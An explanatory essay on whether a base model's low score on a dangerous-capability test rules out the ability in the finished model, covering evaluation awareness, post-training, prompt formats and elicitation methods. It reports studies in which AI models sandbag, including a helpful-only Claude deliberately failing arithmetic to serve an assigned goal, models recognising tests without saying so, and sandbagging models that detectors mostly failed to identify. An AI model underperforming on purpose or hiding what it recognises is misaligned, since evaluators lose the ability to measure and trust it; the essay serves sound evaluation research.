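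Newer finished models name authors openly. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. The models rarely refused, perhaps partly because the prompt told them to give their best answer even when unsure.

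Desai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training made these models better or worse at naming authors. But a developer could have discovered the ability without a base model, just by asking the finished model directly.

### The argument from a low score

Using a low base-model score to rule out an ability in the finished model requires four premises:

1. Nothing in its training has given the base model a motive to hide the ability.
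2. If the finished model has the ability, it acquired it in pretraining.
3. If the base model has the ability and no motive to hide it, the test's prompts bring it out.
4. The base model's score is low.

If all four premises are true, the finished model lacks the ability, because otherwise the base model would have had it too and would have scored high. The argument is valid, so its strength depends on the premises.

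### Motives and evaluation awareness

Developers do not reward a base model for scoring low, so it has no trained motive like the chess program's. But pretraining can teach behaviour with a similar effect. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* describes base models fine-tuned on harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful requests. Since the mathematics data gave them no reason to refuse, they had probably picked up the habit during pretraining, from text by or about AI assistants.

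To sandbag only on tests, a model must also recognise a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it at four training stages of two Olmo 3 models. They compared the models' internal activations on 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They then used the average difference to distinguish honesty-test prompts from real users' requests. In the base models, this already worked better than chance at some layers.

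That result alone is weak evidence that the model has a reason to hide. A model that predicts text well has to distinguish exams from conversations, because different text follows each. The honesty test and the users' requests also differed in topic, style and length.

Heidari and colleagues then used a language model to check 3,000 outputs from each version for signs of evaluation awareness. It flagged 0.5% of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter base model and 0.9% from the 32-billion-parameter one. After instruction tuning, the figures were 3.7% and 3.4%. However, it put 12 of the larger base model's outputs in the highest category, strategic adaptation to the test, compared with 2 after instruction tuning. Counts this small could easily be classification errors, but they are a reason not to assume that a base model never writes such text.

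Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a similarly low rate when they sampled eight responses to each of 444 safety prompts. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the base model's chains of reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Only 68% of its responses included the marker that ends the reasoning, so formatting failures may have hidden some cases. The rate was much higher during instruction tuning, fell after preference tuning and rose again during reinforcement learning.

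The training data partly explain this pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the responses to 6,735 prompts shared by the first two stages of post-training. In the instruction-tuning data, 21% of the responses mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred responses in the preference data. A model can therefore learn to mention tests by imitation, and a base model could learn the same habit if its mid-training data included such reasoning.

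Counting these mentions gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

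Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign "§" when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method to detect this recognition from the model's activations, and none was reliable. They call the original Qwen3.5-27B their base model, but it had already been through post-training, so the study provides little evidence about base models in the strict sense. The results suggest that testers cannot yet rely on such methods to find awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

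Base models show little sign of hiding abilities on purpose, though almost all the direct evidence comes from Olmo 3. The case against deliberate hiding is weaker for a base model whose mid-training included many conversations with AI assistants.

### Whether the ability comes from pretraining

The second premise fails whenever post-training adds the ability. This could well happen with software repair and other long tasks, because developers train models on them extensively. A base model could then truly lack an ability that the finished model has, so even a perfect test of the base model would give false reassurance.

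An ability can also combine knowledge from pretraining with a skill the model develops later. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the Reddit accounts behind comments. For users it rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at maximum effort. For users it rated as very familiar, accuracy was 88% at low effort and 89% at maximum effort.

The model probably learned how these users write mainly from pretraining, but it sometimes needed long reasoning to find the right name. Developers generally strengthen long reasoning after pretraining. A base model with the same knowledge could therefore score low on this test because it couldn't reason for long enough to use that knowledge.

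### Whether the prompt brings the ability out

Format changes have moved base-model scores by more than 50 points, so the third premise often fails. Laubrock's tests of true and false statements show how it can fail even when the prompt looks clear and the model answers in the right form. The models had to answer "True" or "False" to simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China".

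The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models separated true from false simple statements almost perfectly. The table shows how well they and two other models did on negated statements. Each figure, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity measure, is the probability that a model prefers "True" more strongly for a true statement than for a false one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
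|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 71% | 99% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 27% | about 100% | about 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | about 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | about 100% | not available | about 100% |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, so their accuracy was about 50%. A tester might have concluded from that score that the models knew no geography, but their answers to the simple statements show that they knew some.

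It is less clear whether these two models could handle the word "not". Laubrock trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in every base model. Laubrock takes this to mean that the models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result. But every statement in this set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country it names. A probe could learn that rule from its training labels even if the model had ignored the "not".

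Another probe supports this doubt. Laubrock trained it on the simple statements and applied it to the negated ones, where it tended to rank false statements above true ones in both base models. The models' main signal therefore seems to have been whether the city and the country matched. The low scores do not show whether fine-tuning taught the models to take "not" into account or brought out a skill they already had.

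### How low is low enough

A low score on a short test is compatible with a small but real success rate. If a model fails all 50 independent attempts at similar tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a task many times and check the results.

### Helpful-only models as a check

A helpful-only model avoids several of these problems. It follows instructions, can work through long tasks, and includes whatever post-training has added, so it is usually a better check than a base model for software, cyberattacks and other work with many steps. But training a model to be helpful-only doesn't guarantee that it will perform as well as it can.

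*Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two open models. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. The researchers also gave models a goal, then told them that doing well on simple arithmetic would interfere with it. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on the arithmetic much more often than the normal version. The normal version often recognised the setup as a test and ignored it, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

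This experiment shows that removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its sandbagging. The researchers trained better-behaved helpful-only models by teaching them a consistent character, but some of those models sandbagged more than the normal versions did. The experiment gave the models an explicit reason to fail, so it doesn't show that helpful-only models sandbag on ordinary tests.

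### What developers report

Developers have published little that would let outsiders compare versions of a model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies' safety reports rarely gave results from both before and after safety measures were added. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, OpenAI gave both for o1, Anthropic gave results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not for the versions with safety measures, and Google gave results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with safety measures. Even a model without safety measures is usually not a base model, because its developer has normally trained it to follow instructions.

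More recently, developers have differed in which model versions they report testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies, lists tests of helpful-only models at some developers and no reported tests at others. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results only for a near-final version. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests of the final candidate, several helpful-only versions and several earlier versions with safety training, but does not list a base model among the versions tested.

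Anthropic also checked the Opus 4.6 tests for sandbagging and refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that the company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version, and had a language model grade them. This check is most likely to catch a model that wrote about holding back.

Developers seem to publish very few, if any, comparisons of the base, helpful-only and final versions of one model on the same dangerous-capability tests. Without these comparisons, outsiders can't tell how often testing a base model would have revealed something that testing the other two versions did not.

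### Why high scores are better evidence

A high score on a difficult test is usually strong evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to produce many correct solutions by chance. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also result from a misleading prompt, output that runs on past the answer, an answer the grader can't read, or a scaffold that rejects valid commands.

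A model can succeed on a task without having the ability the task is meant to test, for three main reasons. It may have memorised the answers, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably had for many MATH500 problems. It may guess correctly when there are few possible answers or when it gets many attempts. Or the setup may unintentionally help it, as when it takes over another agent's half-finished repair.

### How much a low score should change a belief

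Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a base model has an ability and that it lacks it. A model that lacks the ability scores low 98% of the time, and the other 2% covers lucky guesses and the like. Let $b$ be the chance that a model *with* the ability also scores low, because the test fails to bring it out. After a low score, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{lacks the ability} \mid \text{low score}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times b} = \frac{0.98}{0.98 + b}$$

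These are the results for several invented values of $b$, along with the same calculation for a high score:

| Chance that an able model scores low ($b$) | Probability of inability after a low score | Probability of ability after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% | 96% |
| 10% | 91% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 98% |

If a test misses an ability 80% of the time, a low score raises the probability that the model lacks the ability only from 50% to 55%, while a high score raises the probability that the model has it from 50% to 91%. If the test misses the ability only 10% of the time, a low score raises the probability that the model lacks it to about 91%.

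Repeating a poor test can add little evidence that a model lacks an ability. If $b$ is 80% and three tests fail independently, three low scores raise the probability of inability to 65%. But tests that share a bad format do not fail independently, and if that format always hides the ability, the second and third low scores add no evidence.

These figures concern only the base model. Suppose a tester is 91% sure that the base model lacks the ability and thinks post-training has a 30% chance of adding it if it is missing. If post-training never removes the ability, the probability that the finished model lacks it is 0.91 × 0.70, or about 64%. Improving the base-model test cannot change the 30% chance that post-training adds a missing ability.

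### Making a low score more informative

A tester can make a low score more informative by reducing $b$. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a base model can find memory errors in C programs.

The tester adds positive controls, which are tasks the model is known to be able to do, in the same format and at similar length. These could be programs with simpler faults that the model has found in other tests. If it misses those too, the setup is probably keeping it from showing its ability, and its low score on memory errors is weak evidence that it can't find them.

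The share of controls that the model fails is also a rough estimate of $b$. If it fails 2 out of 20, the estimate is 10%, which corresponds to 91% in the table. But with only 20 controls, $b$ could be as high as about 32%, in which case a low score would raise the probability of inability only to 76%. Writing more controls takes time, and each one needs independent evidence that the model can do it.

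Controls also cannot detect a problem that affects only the main task. The simple statements are a good control for geography and for the true-or-false format. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models passed them but did badly on the negated statements, which differed by little more than the word "not".

Next, the tester presents the same programs in different documents, such as a code review, a security report and an exam with an answer key, each with and without solved examples. This multiplies the number of runs. It also takes skill, because each prompt must resemble a document the model could have learned from.

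Trying more formats also makes a high score by luck more likely. If a model without the ability had a 2% chance of scoring high with each of 20 formats, independently, it would have a 33% chance of scoring high with at least one. Testing the winning format on new programs guards against this. Even a long search cannot rule out that an untried format would work better.

Repeated sampling can reveal an ability that a single attempt would miss. A model that finds an error in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 100. If it fails all 100, its success rate is probably below about 3%. The 100 attempts take 100 times as much computing as one and require a reliable way to check the answers. With a yes-or-no question, guessing would soon produce a correct answer, so the model should have to identify the faulty line and supply an input that triggers the error. Repetition also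 can't fix a prompt that misleads the model on every attempt.

Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones makes a low score easier to interpret. Suppose the model succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts to find memory errors, a score of 2%. If the scoring program could read 190 of the answers, nearly all the failures were wrong answers. If it could read only 80, the other 120 attempts gave little information about the model's ability. The same 2% is much better evidence of inability in the first case.

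When a test scores probabilities instead of written answers, the tester can add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers. Laubrock set aside results where this total was below 30%, as it was for the two Gemma 3 base models on the negated statements (18% and 25%).

Someone has to read a sample of the outputs to set up these counts, and the categories can overlap. A model may write an unreadable answer because it cannot locate the error, and a misleading prompt can lead to a readable wrong answer, as with the negated statements.

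The last step is to fine-tune the model briefly on the form of the task and test it again. Password-locked models often needed very little training to recover a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar result from a contest in which one team built sandbagging models and another tried to detect them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model.

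The detecting team found it much harder to tell which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of five correctly without training access and two of five with it. A large gain after training was a useful sign of sandbagging but could also occur in models that were not sandbagging. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should therefore run this training step whether or not there are other signs of sandbagging.

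Test results can be misleading when a model is fine-tuned on a different kind of task from the one being tested. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correct judgments of whether a news text came from a person or an AI. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, it became more likely to get the answer backwards, perhaps because signs of AI authorship in news can be signs of human authorship in chats. If the tester had used only chat messages, fine-tuning would have seemed to remove an ability.

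Laubrock's study also included comparison copies of the model, trained on the same conversations with no added judgments, with random labels, with labels based on a stereotype about formal language, or with an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same texts. A tester could similarly train one copy on correct reports of memory errors and another on reports in the same layout about an unrelated property of the code. If both improved equally on new programs, the gain would probably come from learning the format. If only the first improved, its examples might have taught it something about memory errors or brought out an ability it already had.

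These comparisons require many training runs. Laubrock used 15, three for each of the five conditions. Correct demonstrations may also be hard to get for open-ended tasks, and writing them for some dangerous tasks would create a risk. Training only on harmless tasks avoids that risk, but some base models still often refused harmful requests after such training.

If the score stays low after suitable fine-tuning, it is much more likely that the model lacks the ability. The tester still can't rule out that a different kind of training would bring the ability out, or that the developer will add it later.
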